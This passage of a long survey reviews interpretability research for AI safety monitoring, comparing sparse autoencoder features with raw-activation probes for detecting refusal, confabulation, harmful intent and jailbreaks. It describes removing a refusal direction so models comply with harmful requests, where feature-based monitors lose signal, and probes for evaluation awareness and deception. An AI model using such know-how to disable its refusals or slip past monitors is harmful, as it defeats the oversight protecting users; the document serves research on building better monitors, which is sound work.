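If a concept is divided among many features, a developer needs a way to find them all. Engels and colleagues looked for features with similar decoder directions. This method can miss related features, because two features that represent the same circle can have perpendicular directions, and features for opposite sides of it may point in opposite directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead group features by when they fire.

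Simple correlation is a poor guide, because two features can fire together only because each tends to fire with a third. The links that the team measured in its synthetic tests avoid this problem. They come from the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Let $s_i$ be $+1$ when feature $i$ fires and $-1$ when it doesn't. The model scores each pattern of firing by adding one term for every feature and one for every pair:

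$$E = h_1 s_1 + h_2 s_2 + \dots + J_{12}\,s_1 s_2 + J_{13}\,s_1 s_3 + \dots$$

The probability of the pattern is proportional to $e^{E}$. The number $h_i$ accounts for how often feature $i$ fires in general, and $J_{ij}$ measures the direct link between features $i$ and $j$. It is positive if they tend to fire together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Fitting the model means finding the values of $h$ and $J$ that best match the observed patterns.

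Suppose three features A, B and C each fire half the time, with links of 1 between A and B and between B and C, but no link between A and C. The correlation between A and B is then about 0.76. The correlation between A and C is about 0.58, which looks substantial even though they have no direct link. The fitted $J$ distinguishes direct links from indirect correlations like this one. It also keeps the negative links that shattering produces, such as one between features for Monday and Tuesday.

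The researchers compared five measures of similarity on nine features, three each for colours, days and temperature. The Ising links and a simpler measure, the chance that one feature fires given that another does, separated the three concepts most clearly. Similarity between decoder directions and correlation between feature values failed to separate them. The test was small, and the researchers had chosen the features using known examples of each concept.

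They also ran the method on a whole BatchTopK feature set without specifying any concepts. It produced groups for temperature, colours and political bias, which they had already studied. It also produced a group they had not looked for, which tracked how uncertain or imprecise a measurement was in scientific text. A safety team could use the method this way to find a concept that no one had thought to monitor.

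Features that respond to several unrelated things can make the groups less distinct. Grouping also can't recover a signal that ended up in the reconstruction error, because it only uses which features fire. Bhalla and colleagues describe grouping as a workaround until someone builds autoencoders that learn whole shapes.

### Refusal

Refusal, a behavior that matters for safety, at first seemed to depend on a single direction. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues found this direction by subtracting a model's average activations on harmless prompts from its average activations on harmful ones. Removing the direction from the activations made models much less likely to refuse harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

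Removing a direction $r$ of length 1 means subtracting however much of it the activation contains:

$$x' = x - (x \cdot r)\,r$$

The activation (3, 1) has a reading of 2.6 along (0.6, 0.8). Subtracting its component along that direction leaves (1.44, −1.08), which has a reading of zero. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found that this kind of removal works for more than one direction. Several independent directions could each control refusal, and together they formed what the researchers call concept cones.

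In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model refuses in the same way whatever the reason. They assembled 11 sets of prompts that a model should decline or that it declines by mistake. Some were requests for hate speech or help with crimes. Others were too vague to answer, required something the model can't do, or addressed it as a person ("Why did you hit me?"). For each set, they computed a direction from the activations just before the answer began, using 32 prompts that called for a refusal and 32 harmless ones.

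In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost perpendicular. When the team drew new prompts from the same category, the cosines were mostly between 0.97 and 0.99, so sampling noise can't explain the differences between directions. The directions fell into two clusters, one for harmful or sensitive requests and one for requests that were unclear or beyond the model's abilities.

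Adding any of the 11 directions at full strength nevertheless raised Gemma's refusal rate by much the same amount. It refused more than 90% of harmful prompts and more than 90% of harmless ones, up from 50% of each in this deliberately balanced test. The choice of direction mainly affected the reason Gemma gave. With the direction from prompts that treat the model as a person, it cited its nature or limitations in every refusal in a small sample. With the direction from incomplete requests, it called the request unclear in 76% of refusals, even though the prompts were harmful and clear. The pattern was weaker in the other two models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B, where the direction from prompts that treat the model as a person most often led to refusals on safety grounds.

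Removing directions gave different results. On a shared set of harmful prompts that Gemma normally refused, removing any one category's direction ended at most 14% of the refusals, while removing a single direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories ended 81%. Llama's results were similar, with at most 39% for any one category and 70% for the mixture. In Qwen, however, removing one category's direction alone ended 74% of the refusals. Overall, the categories seem to share a large component that no single category's direction isolates well.

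Joad and colleagues looked for the features involved in refusal using published autoencoders for Gemma, which have 16,384 features per layer. They scored each feature by how much more often it fired before a refusal of a harmful prompt than before an answer to a harmless one, and listed the top 1,000 for each of 11 categories. At layer 20, 893 features appeared on all 11 lists. Across the three layers they examined, the 11 lists together contained only about 1,200 distinct features per layer. The features that were not on every list were more specific, such as those associated with curt "I don't understand" replies or with legal disclaimers.

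That overlap probably exaggerates how much the categories share. Ten of the 11 lists used harmless prompts from the same pool, so a feature that happens to be rare in that pool would score well on all of them. A cutoff of a thousand features is also generous. In the team's steering tests, using ten features worked best, and lower-ranked ones mostly added noise.

It is also unclear how much of the core concerns refusal. The prompts Gemma refused were mostly harmful and the ones it answered were harmless, so a feature that detects harmful requests would score as highly as one that detects an upcoming refusal. The researchers also compared harmless prompts that Gemma wrongly refused with harmless prompts it answered. The resulting direction was nearly perpendicular to the main one (cosine about 0.10). They had few such prompts, but the result suggests that much of the "refusal" direction represents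 the harmfulness of the request. A monitor built on these features might therefore miss refusals of harmless questions.

The labels also changed with the prompts. Joad and colleagues asked GPT-4 to describe the main features several times, each time showing it the strongest examples from a different set of prompts. GPT-4 described feature 7137 as detecting requests with missing input when it saw examples from every category. When it saw only the crime prompts, it described the feature as detecting requests for malware and for exposing people's private details. For the set of requests the model can't fulfil, it described the same feature as detecting requests to transcribe attached media. A developer searching for malware features would find this one or miss it depending on which prompts were used to produce the labels.

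Refusal is therefore a mixed case for a monitor. Averaging the decoder directions of the ten best features was enough to make Gemma refuse almost everything, so the concept is not spread too thinly for features to capture. But no one has shown that a single feature fires on every kind of refusal and only on refusal.

### Confabulation

A model that doesn't know an answer can refuse, or it can confidently invent one, which is called confabulation. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) looks for traces of this choice in the model before it writes its first word. Kazei asked Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, 784 factual questions about well-known facts, obscure facts, and events after its training data ends. The model answered 235 correctly, confabulated on 402, and refused 147, all of them about events after its training data ends.

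A linear probe on the last layer separated upcoming refusals from confabulations with an AUC of 0.944. Some of this could be due to the wording of the questions, since a question about 2025, for example, is more likely to lead to a refusal whatever the model's internal state. Kazei therefore trained four other classifiers using only information about the question, such as its words, length, subject and expected difficulty. The probe's accuracy was 7.4 percentage points higher than that of the best of these. The margin was 9.6 points on questions about events after the training data, where the model sometimes refused and sometimes didn't. The equivalent margin was 16.3 points in Gemma 2 2B and only 2.2 in Llama 3.2 3B, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

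Kazei then looked for the same distinction in a published sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features, 50 of them active on each token. On the refusal side he found a group of features for tone, which covered hedging about the present moment, official-sounding deference, polite phrasing, the word "please", the first person, apology, and the words that open a refusal, usually "As of my knowledge cutoff". The hedging feature was the strongest discriminator.

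These features would be hard to use as a monitor. Feature 2191, the one for opening words, fired on all 147 refusals but also on 49% of the confabulations. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever this feature fired would catch every refusal, but only about 43% of its alarms would be correct. A higher threshold might improve this. The apology feature fired on 97% of refusals even though the model never apologised in them, and strengthening it did not produce apologies. Someone checking the feature's label against the model's text would conclude that it was misfiring.

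Kazei added feature 2191's decoder direction to the activation on 30 questions that the model had originally answered wrongly. At a sufficient strength, the most likely first word became a refusal opening on all 30, but only about a third of the resulting answers were refusals. In the rest, the model wrote something like "As of 2024" and then answered anyway. Forcing it to begin with those words, without changing the activations, had the same result. The feature seems to control how the answer begins, and the rest seems to follow from the words already written.

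Kazei found nothing comparable for confabulation. The features that fired more often before wrong answers tracked the topic, the phrasing of the question or the format of an attempted answer. He concludes that this model attempts an answer by default, and confabulates when it does so without the necessary fact. Other researchers have described the reverse in Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma 2, where refusal is the default and features for familiar people or things suppress it.

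However, the autoencoder explained only about half of the variance in these activations. The rest went into the reconstruction error, which a search through features can't examine, so Kazei cautions that a signal may exist even where no feature was found. The autoencoder was also trained on the base model, before the model was taught to follow instructions. If that later training created a signal for confabulation, the autoencoder could not have learned a feature for it.

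The probe's ability to separate the two groups doesn't show that confabulation is a distributed concept either, even though no feature marks it. A probe can separate refusals from confabulations by detecting refusals alone. When Kazei translated the probe's direction into the words it makes more likely, the refusal end gave variants of "as", while the other end had no theme.

Comparing correct answers with incorrect ones would be a better test, because if a model represents its own confabulation, its activations should differ when it answers correctly. In Qwen3-1.7B, a probe for correctness beat the question-only classifiers by 2.4 points overall but did slightly worse than they did on obscure questions alone. Confabulation may therefore be absent from this model's activations, or present in a form that a linear probe can't detect. Llama 3.2 3B is a more promising model in which to look for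 a distributed signal. Its correctness probe beat the question-only classifiers by 21 to 25 points on two other sets of questions, and most of this advantage remained after Kazei excluded refusals.

### The case that the neurons are already legible

All of these studies used directions or features that researchers computed after training. The model also has its own built-in units, called neurons. Each layer contains a block of thousands of them. Each neuron computes one number from the activation, then adds its own fixed direction to the activation in proportion to that number. Researchers largely gave up on interpreting individual neurons because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. They proposed superposition as an explanation and sparse autoencoders as a remedy.

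*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argued that this was a mistake. Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find some of the original evidence. In one famous example, a car detector in the image model InceptionV1 appeared to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. He and his colleague Chris Olah had taken this to mean that the model was storing the car in a combination of neurons for later layers to recover. When Cammarata re-examined the model, he found that no later neuron reads that combination. He also retrained it with newer architectural improvements but the same size and data, and the share of readable neurons in the last layer rose from almost none to 99–100%.

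Cammarata's main figure for language models comes from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. Neurons can take positive or negative values, and he counts each sign, or "pole", separately. About 90% of the poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and he and his colleagues did not yet understand 2 to 4%. Many apparent mixtures had a history that explained them. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata says the percentages depend on the threshold for weak activity and on what counts as one thing.

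In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only a few of its many groups of neurons (experts). Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' values to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents describe what each neuron does. Another model used the descriptions to judge whether a neuron would fire on a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text. This is an easy comparison, since most random text has nothing to do with any given neuron. In a harder test, the judge used a description to simulate a neuron's values token by token, and the simulated values repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

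Other groups have reached compatible conclusions. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a set of units as sparse autoencoder features. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what makes neurons fire and what they add to the activation. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B looks like an arbitrary mixture when judged by its inputs, but its output is the name "John", which it helps the model produce both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper.

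Replies followed within weeks. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) pointed out that Tigges and colleagues took their sparsity figures from one model. The group repeated the measurement on 23 open models, counting how many neurons each had to keep to limit the rise in prediction error to the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has far more neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number is more relevant than the share for anyone who has to read the neurons.

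In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee found that neurons in mixture-of-experts models respond to fewer unrelated things than neurons in ordinary models, especially when each token goes to a smaller fraction of the experts. Some of this may come from how the model sorts tokens among experts, because if an expert only receives tokens of a certain kind, its neurons will look selective whatever they do. When inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method in two such models, the neurons looked almost as selective as they did under the model's own sorting. The group has not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied.

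In another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argued that a description of a neuron is useful for safety only if it holds in unfamiliar situations, and proposed testing descriptions on jailbreaks, system prompts, gibberish and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. The post contains no experiments, but the refusal features in Gemma are an example of the problem, since their labels changed from one set of prompts to another. There is no obvious reason why descriptions of neurons would not have the same problem.

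### Is the spread in the model or in the feature set?

Cammarata's thesis can be reconciled with the findings about curved concepts, and three of the researchers behind *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* also worked on the study of curved concepts in Llama. A concept can depend on many neurons even if each neuron has only one job. Suppose 90% of a model's neurons each do a single, describable thing. Flattery could still depend on a hundred of them, and a monitor that checked them one at a time would miss it for the same reason that it would miss a concept spread over a hundred features. For example, Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represented something related to the fact.

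The published neuron figures mostly describe how many functions each neuron has. To show that the feature set causes the spread, researchers would need to take a concept that an autoencoder divides among many features and count how many neurons it takes to detect it equally well. If a few are enough, the autoencoder did the dividing, but if it takes dozens, the concept is also spread across the model's neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, come closest to this test. They chose neurons using descriptions and example passages, without labelled training data, and the neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches by keyword or similarity. Classifiers trained on labelled examples usually did better still, as expected if some of the signal lay outside the chosen neurons, though better weighting of the same neurons might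 also close the gap.

Part of the spread is certainly in the model. The circle for the days of the week and the different refusal directions appear in raw activations, so replacing the autoencoder would not change them. A concept that occupies two dimensions can't be reduced to one feature without losing information. But the Llama autoencoders used many more features than the shapes have dimensions because of how they divide the activations.

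Comparing autoencoders with one another supports this. Bhalla and colleagues checked whether different designs had learned matching features and found that the decoder directions matched poorly. If Llama itself divided the years into certain pieces, different autoencoders should tend to find those pieces. On the points belonging to a particular concept, the features taken together did describe nearly the same shape, but this agreement is less informative because all the autoencoders reconstruct the same activations fairly well.

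For refusal, the most useful missing evidence is a larger set of harmless prompts that models wrongly refuse, since these separate refusing from noticing harm. If the 11 directions became more alike after researchers removed the effects of harmfulness and topic, much of their apparent variety would come from the prompts. For confabulation, researchers could train an autoencoder on Llama 3.2 3B's own activations, including many from confabulated answers, and look for the correctness signal that Kazei's probe found in that model. Finding a single feature that tracked the signal would suggest that the problem was the Qwen feature set. If only a combination of many features tracked it, across several autoencoders, and the model's neurons showed the same pattern, the signal would be spread out in the model itself.

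## Detectors built on features compared with detectors built on raw activations

Researchers can compare the two kinds of detector without first working out how the model encodes a concept, as long as they have labelled examples of it. They train one classifier on the features and another on the raw activations, using the same examples, and test both on held-out examples.

An autoencoder computes its features from the activation, so they can't contain information that the activation lacks, and they usually contain less because of reconstruction error. When training examples are plentiful and resemble the test examples, a classifier on the raw activation should therefore do at least as well as one on the features. The features have a better chance of outperforming the raw activation when training examples are scarce, mislabelled or unlike the ones the detector will be used on. A raw activation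 has thousands of numbers, and a classifier can find accidental patterns in them. If a few features matched real concepts, a classifier limited to those features would have fewer accidental patterns to learn.

### A test on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues designed their study to give features that chance. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, ranging from easy ones, such as whether a text contains the phrase "living room", to hard ones, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. They ran the prompts through Gemma 2 9B and took activations from layer 20, where classifiers on raw activations worked best. To get features, they used published autoencoders with about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million features, choosing the least sparse version of each because those gave the best classifiers. As before, each feature classifier used the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most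 between the two classes.

In a test they call the "quiver of arrows", the researchers modeled a practitioner choosing among five standard methods for raw activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network. The practitioner picks the method with the highest AUC on validation examples, and the researchers then measure its AUC on separate test examples. They used this procedure because simply reporting the best of many detectors would have favored the side with more entries. They then repeated it with feature classifiers added to the options. If features offer something new, the practitioner's test AUC should rise.

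With up to 1,024 training examples and no added difficulties, the practitioner chose a feature classifier on 14 of the 113 tasks, and having that option slightly lowered the average test AUC. An extra option can lower test AUC because a classifier sometimes gets the best validation score by luck.

The researchers then made the tasks harder in four ways. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, varied the share of positives from 5% to 95%, and flipped up to half the labels. On eight tasks, they also changed the test prompts, for example by translating them or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. Validation examples would mislead the practitioner when labels were wrong or test prompts were different, so in those two conditions they compared one feature classifier with logistic regression on the raw activation.

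Features brought no average improvement at any level of scarcity, imbalance or label noise, and they often did worse on the changed prompts. The results for scarcity, imbalance and label noise also held in Llama 3.1 8B, although features did better on a few more tasks there. Across eight autoencoder designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, newer designs scored slightly higher, but the trend was not statistically significant.

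The "living room" task shows how a feature can fail when the prompts change language. A feature labelled as being about living rooms and parlours detected the phrase in English with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the test prompts into French. They then had GPT-4o translate the phrase into 15 languages. The feature fired most strongly on the English and not at all on the French.

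Of the classifier's other features, the eight that differed most between the classes were no better. They all scored between 0.45 and 0.65 in French, and the highest-scoring one had a label about laboratory equipment. The autoencoder may have a feature for the French phrase, but training on English examples would not have led the classifier to use it. The earlier threat detector had the same problem because its training examples included no blackmail.

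Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether the classifiers relied on irrelevant features. For three tasks, they had OpenAI's o1 model rank eight features by how relevant their labels seemed, then dropped the lowest-ranked ones. Going from eight features to one raised the AUC on changed prompts by 0.024 for "living room" and by 0.052 for a task on logical entailment. It didn't help with identifying politicians among historical figures. (They report a 0.077 increase for that task in the main text, but it was presumably a decrease, since they also conclude that the task needs all eight features and say in the appendix that pruning failed.) The gains were much smaller than the losses from changing the prompts, so irrelevant features can't be the main cause of those losses.

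### Accuracy against the number of features

Researchers can use the same data to see how widely a feature set spreads a concept. They fit a classifier to the single best feature, then to the best two, four, eight and so on, and plot the AUC against $k$, the number of features. The curve starts high and stays flat if one feature carries the concept, but rises slowly if many features share it.

In the earlier flattery example, the AUC rises from 0.58 with one feature to 0.66 with four, 0.80 with 16, 0.96 with 64 and 0.98 with all 100. If a single feature contained all the signal, the AUC would be 0.98 at $k = 1$.

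Kantamneni and colleagues plotted these curves for their tasks, up to 512 features. Nearly all the curves kept rising as they added features, most of them fairly smoothly, though a few jumped at a particular $k$. With only the best single feature, the AUC was 0.999 for "living room", 0.94 for recognising basketball players and 0.83 for recognising actors.

These curves help distinguish a distributed concept from one captured by a single mislabelled feature. One feature detected places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, yet its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Searching the labels would have missed this feature, but the curve shows that one feature is enough to detect the concept.

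But a curve that starts high doesn't prove that the feature tracks the intended concept. Another feature, whose label mentioned mathematical and programming notation, separated categories of news story with an AUC of about 0.99, apparently by responding to the length of the text. A curve that rises slowly can also be misleading, because the usual method ranks features one at a time and may choose 16 that all carry the same information. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead ranks features by how much their firing reveals about the label, and includes 20 randomly chosen active features as a control. Plotting the raw probe's AUC on the same graph also helps, because a curve that levels off well below it suggests that some of the signal is in the reconstruction error.

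Another way to check whether a concept is spread across many features is to compare a probe's direction with each feature's direction. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) did this for a probe that detects whether Gemma 3 1B is responding to a test or to an ordinary user. No feature had a cosine similarity above 0.20 with the probe. If the features were perpendicular, it would take at least 25 of them to rebuild the probe's direction. However, most of the features that differed strongly between the two kinds of prompt tracked formatting, so the probe's direction may be partly a collection of formatting cues. Training also adjusts a probe's weights to cancel noise, so a feature can be a good detector without pointing in the same direction as the probe.

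### Harmful intent

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test on detecting harmful user requests, which safety teams care about. They took harmful requests from one public dataset and harmless ones from another, and added jailbreaks (wording meant to get a model to comply) to some of the harmful requests. They also made harmless prompts that looked harmful, for example by asking the model only to count the words in a dangerous request. The training set had 4,046 examples. A further 3,850 test prompts came from other datasets and used new jailbreaks and new ways of making harmless prompts look harmful, such as asking for synonyms of the key words.

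A linear probe on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.999 on new ones. No single feature could fit even the training examples well. Classifiers with roughly 5 to 20 features came close to the probe on familiar prompts but did distinctly worse on new ones. The researchers had expected these classifiers to do better than the probe on new prompts, because a classifier with only a few features seemed less likely to pick up accidental patterns. They had also worried that the autoencoders had been trained on too little chat data, but further training on chat closed only about half the gap.

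They then fitted a linear probe to the rebuilt activations to measure how much of the loss comes from the reconstruction error. Its AUC was only 0.002 below the raw probe's on familiar test prompts but 0.048 below it on new ones. When the autoencoders were trained further on chat, the gap on new prompts shrank to 0.039. So some of the signal that carries over to new jailbreaks seems to lie in the reconstruction error, and a developer who tested only on familiar prompts would hardly notice the loss.

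Smith and colleagues suggest several reasons for the rest of the gap. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's own concepts, so even a perfect feature set would need many features to detect it. The autoencoder may have learned the relevant concepts badly, or lack features for some of them. It may also represent accidental patterns as well as real ones, so a detector limited to fewer features would be no less likely to learn the accidental ones. They suspect a mixture. Partly because of these results, the team moved most of its effort away from sparse autoencoders. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, found that probes also beat features at detecting deception.

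### Jailbreak detection and a score below chance

Rahman (2026), in *Do SAE Features Actually Help Detect Jailbreaks?*, compared eight detection methods on six datasets and four models, in a benchmark called SAEGuardBench. Raw activations gave a higher AUC than features in every model:

| Model | Raw activations | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.949 | 0.712 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.922 | 0.709 |
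| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.867 | 0.477 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.000 | 0.949 |

The score of 0.477 for Llama 3.1 8B is slightly worse than guessing. Reversing the classifier's decisions would give only 0.523, so it probably learned almost nothing and fell below 0.5 by chance. It may instead have learned a cue that went with harmful prompts in training and harmless ones in testing. The model's features probably hold some information about jailbreaks, since Kantamneni and colleagues found that features beat raw activations on a few tasks in the same model. A technical mismatch, such as reading the wrong layer or scaling the activations differently from the autoencoder's training data, could also make good features look useless, so the score is weak evidence about Llama's features until someone rules that out.

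Rahman blames the training objective, which barely penalizes an autoencoder for dropping a signal that shifts the activation only slightly. In support of this, one safety-related direction accounted for 13% of the variance in the reconstructed activations and 58% of the variance in the reconstruction error.

That explanation is hard to reconcile with DeepMind's result, in which a probe on the rebuilt activations lost almost no performance on familiar prompts. The two studies used different models and prompts, so both could be right. Fitting a probe to the rebuilt activations in SAEGuardBench would show whether the signal was missing from the features or the classifier had failed to use it. Rahman also reports that 98% of harmful prompts had a safety-related feature among their ten most active. If these features still make poor detectors, they are probably active on many harmless prompts too.

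### Reading the whole prompt

The results on the 113 datasets all came from the last token of each prompt. A user might mention a pathogen in the first line and then write three paragraphs about something else, leaving little trace of the pathogen at the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore also tried max-pooling, which takes each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt. Bricken and colleagues had used this method in their work on biological weapons and found a small advantage for features.

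At first, pooling seemed to help a great deal. Feature classifiers on the last token had beaten the raw-activation methods on 2.2% of tasks, and with pooling they won on 19.6%. But the raw-activation methods were still limited to the last token. Max-pooling doesn't suit raw activations, whose individual numbers have no particular meaning, so the researchers trained a probe that learns which tokens to read:

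$$\text{score} = \sum_t a_t\,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{x_s \cdot q}}$$

Here $x_t$ is the activation on token $t$, the direction $v$ measures the concept, and the direction $q$ determines how much weight each token gets. Once both kinds of detector could use either the last token or the whole prompt, the feature-based detectors won on only 8.7% of tasks. The team drew 60 tasks for this test, but the three percentages correspond to 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46, so they depend on very few tasks.

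Tillman and Mossing (2025) at OpenAI got better results from features in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*. They trained an autoencoder with 512,000 features for GPT-4o and tested detectors for harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions, and the sentiment of film reviews. Max-pooled features generally beat a raw probe on the last token, except on sentiment when there were few examples. They did not test a raw probe that learns which tokens to use. In the earlier study, such a probe removed most of the features' advantage.

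They also tested whether harassment and violence detectors trained on English worked in other languages, and whether such detectors transferred between multi-turn conversations and other text. In two of these four tests, the feature-based detector generalised worse than the raw-activation probe when both performed equally well on familiar text.

When extra computation is acceptable, Tillman and Mossing instead recommend adding a question to the end of the text, such as whether it contains violence, and then fitting a linear probe to the raw activation on the last token. The question presumably leads the model to gather the relevant information there. This "prompted probing" needed fewer labelled examples than detectors built on features, and matched or beat the ordinary probe in all four generalisation tests.

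They found that ten features were competitive with a thousand for detecting harassment when training data was plentiful, so that concept is fairly concentrated in GPT-4o's feature set. They also fitted classifiers to the encoder's values before the threshold removed the weak ones, and after max-pooling these classifiers did not perform substantially differently. The threshold therefore doesn't seem to have hurt these detectors much, though in theory it can erase a thinly spread concept.

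The most favourable result for features comes from Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*. They summed each feature's values over the whole prompt, set each total to 1 if it was above 1 and to 0 otherwise, and gave the classifier all the features instead of a selection. On Gemma 2 models, this classifier detected toxic text in several languages with F1 scores of 0.85 to 0.90. A classifier using raw activations on the last token scored 0.80 to 0.85, and one using a small selection of features scored 0.75 to 0.80. If toxicity is spread over many features, a classifier that uses all of them should do better than one that uses a few.

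Here too, the raw probe saw only the last token. Training on English and testing on other languages also lowered the F1 of the full feature set by 15 to 20%. In the cross-language comparison, the full set gave the highest individual scores, but the small selections averaged higher and varied less. When Kantamneni and colleagues converted 128 pooled features to ones and zeros in the same way, their classifiers got worse. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against attributing the disagreement to pooling alone, because the two studies also differ in their features, classifiers and baselines.

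*Qwen-Scope* (2026) reports good results on toxic text with a simpler detector. The team found features that fired more often on toxic examples than on clean ones, and used a small set of them as a detection rule, without training a classifier. A handful of features can therefore make a useful and readable monitor for some concepts. Toxic text may be an easier target than harmful intent behind an unfamiliar jailbreak, because it often contains recognisable words.

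### Are the comparisons fair?

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected to Smith and colleagues' conclusions in a discussion of their post. He argued that even features that divided activations perfectly into understandable concepts might not produce classifiers that generalise better. In his view, the experiments test the hypothesis that classifiers do better when they depend on only a few concepts, which could be false however good the features are.

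Neel Nanda, a senior author of both the DeepMind post and the 113-dataset study, replied that he would have been content if features had come a close second. He took the large gap to mean the features had missed the right concepts, either because the model has no single concept of harmful intent or because the autoencoders are poor. For someone building a monitor, his argument is stronger, since the monitor has to detect harmful intent whichever explanation is true. Marks's objection matters more for deciding whether better autoencoders would fix the problem.

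*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a linear probe is itself a limited way to read concepts in superposition. Suppose a model has a million concepts, with 100 present at once. The best non-linear methods need around 920 dimensions to recover them, and linear methods need around 20,000. These figures are rough, because the formulas ignore constant factors. Many models have about 4,000 dimensions, which is between the two. The earlier example in which two concepts share one number is a small case of the same problem, since two features could separate the concepts and a linear probe can't.

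In synthetic tests, the researchers trained detectors on some combinations of concepts and tested them on others. Linear probes that were perfect in training failed on the new combinations. A method that was given the true concept directions, and computed the concept values separately for each activation, succeeded almost perfectly. Sparse autoencoders failed, mainly because they had learned the wrong directions. Using the same method with the autoencoders' directions still gave worse results than using it with the true ones.

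The team also tried real activations, learning a set of directions and working out the values separately each time. This method beat top-k autoencoders on all eight datasets in Gemma 2 2B, and it beat raw probes in Pythia-70M, a very small model. An ideal feature set could therefore outperform a linear probe, at least when the label depends on one of the model's own concepts. In one of the paper's illustrations, the label depends on a single concept by construction, but harmful intent, as a group of dataset builders defines it, may not correspond to a single concept in Gemma.

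A commenter on the DeepMind post suggested that the model might have its own concept that agrees with the dataset's labels 98% of the time. A feature for that concept would score lower than a probe fitted to the labels, but it might better predict what the model will do. These comparisons all score detectors against labels for the text, so none of them tests whether the model uses the information that a detector reads.

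Readers of *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* (Kantamneni and Engels, 2025) raised the more practical objection that using the same layer for every task favours raw probes, because they can combine many weakly related directions when a concept has no clear direction at that layer. One respondent agreed in principle but expected the effect to be small. Repeating the 113 tasks with the layer chosen separately for each method would settle the matter, but nobody has done this.

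### Finding problems without labels

Features have been more useful for revealing what a classifier has learned. In an early version of the DeepMind test, one of the best features for detecting harmful requests responded to question marks. The team realised that only the harmless dataset contained questions, and corrected the data. The features therefore contributed to the linear probe's near-perfect score, because without that correction the probe might also have relied on question marks.

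Kantamneni and colleagues found similar cases. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT writing, a feature that fired mostly on punctuation separated the two with an AUC of 0.82. The ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop, and the human ones with a space. In a well-known grammar dataset, a feature for ungrammatical text kept firing on sentences labeled correct. A majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the dataset's labels. On those examples, the single feature was more accurate than a 128-feature classifier or a raw probe, both of which had learned from the wrong labels.

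Kantamneni and Engels could find the same problems using ordinary probes, once they knew how to look. When they ran the raw-activation classifier for ChatGPT writing over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. They still found the features considerably easier to use, because the labels and examples were already online. They also think someone inspecting a probe might miss a misleading cue that was only the second or third strongest.

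A probe also needs examples of what it is meant to detect. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) tests detectors that are trained only on safe prompts and flag anything unusual. For one such detector, switching from raw activations to features raised the average AUC from 0.692 to 0.806 in models with at least 8 billion parameters. That is still far below what probes achieve with labelled examples.

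Marks thinks features will be most valuable when the right labelled data is hard to get. For example, it may be difficult to collect examples that distinguish a model that says what it believes from one that says what the user already believes, because the two often give the same answer. Another participant in the discussion doubted that this would be a common problem, since a team could create the data with the effort it would have spent on interpretability.

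Marks's example was a classifier that guessed people's occupations partly from their gender. He and his colleagues removed the gender features by hand, without any data labelled for gender. Researchers later found that deleting gendered words also worked well, and Marks accepts that this makes the result less impressive. But deleting words would not help if the cue didn't depend on particular words.

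## Measuring what a feature set leaves out of the activations

Comparisons between detectors need labelled examples, so they can reveal gaps only for concepts that someone thought to label. Researchers can also measure how much of the activations a feature set fails to reconstruct, which requires only a large sample of text.

### Variance explained

The usual score starts from the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

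$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\text{average of } \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}, \qquad \text{variance explained} = 1 - \text{FVU}$$

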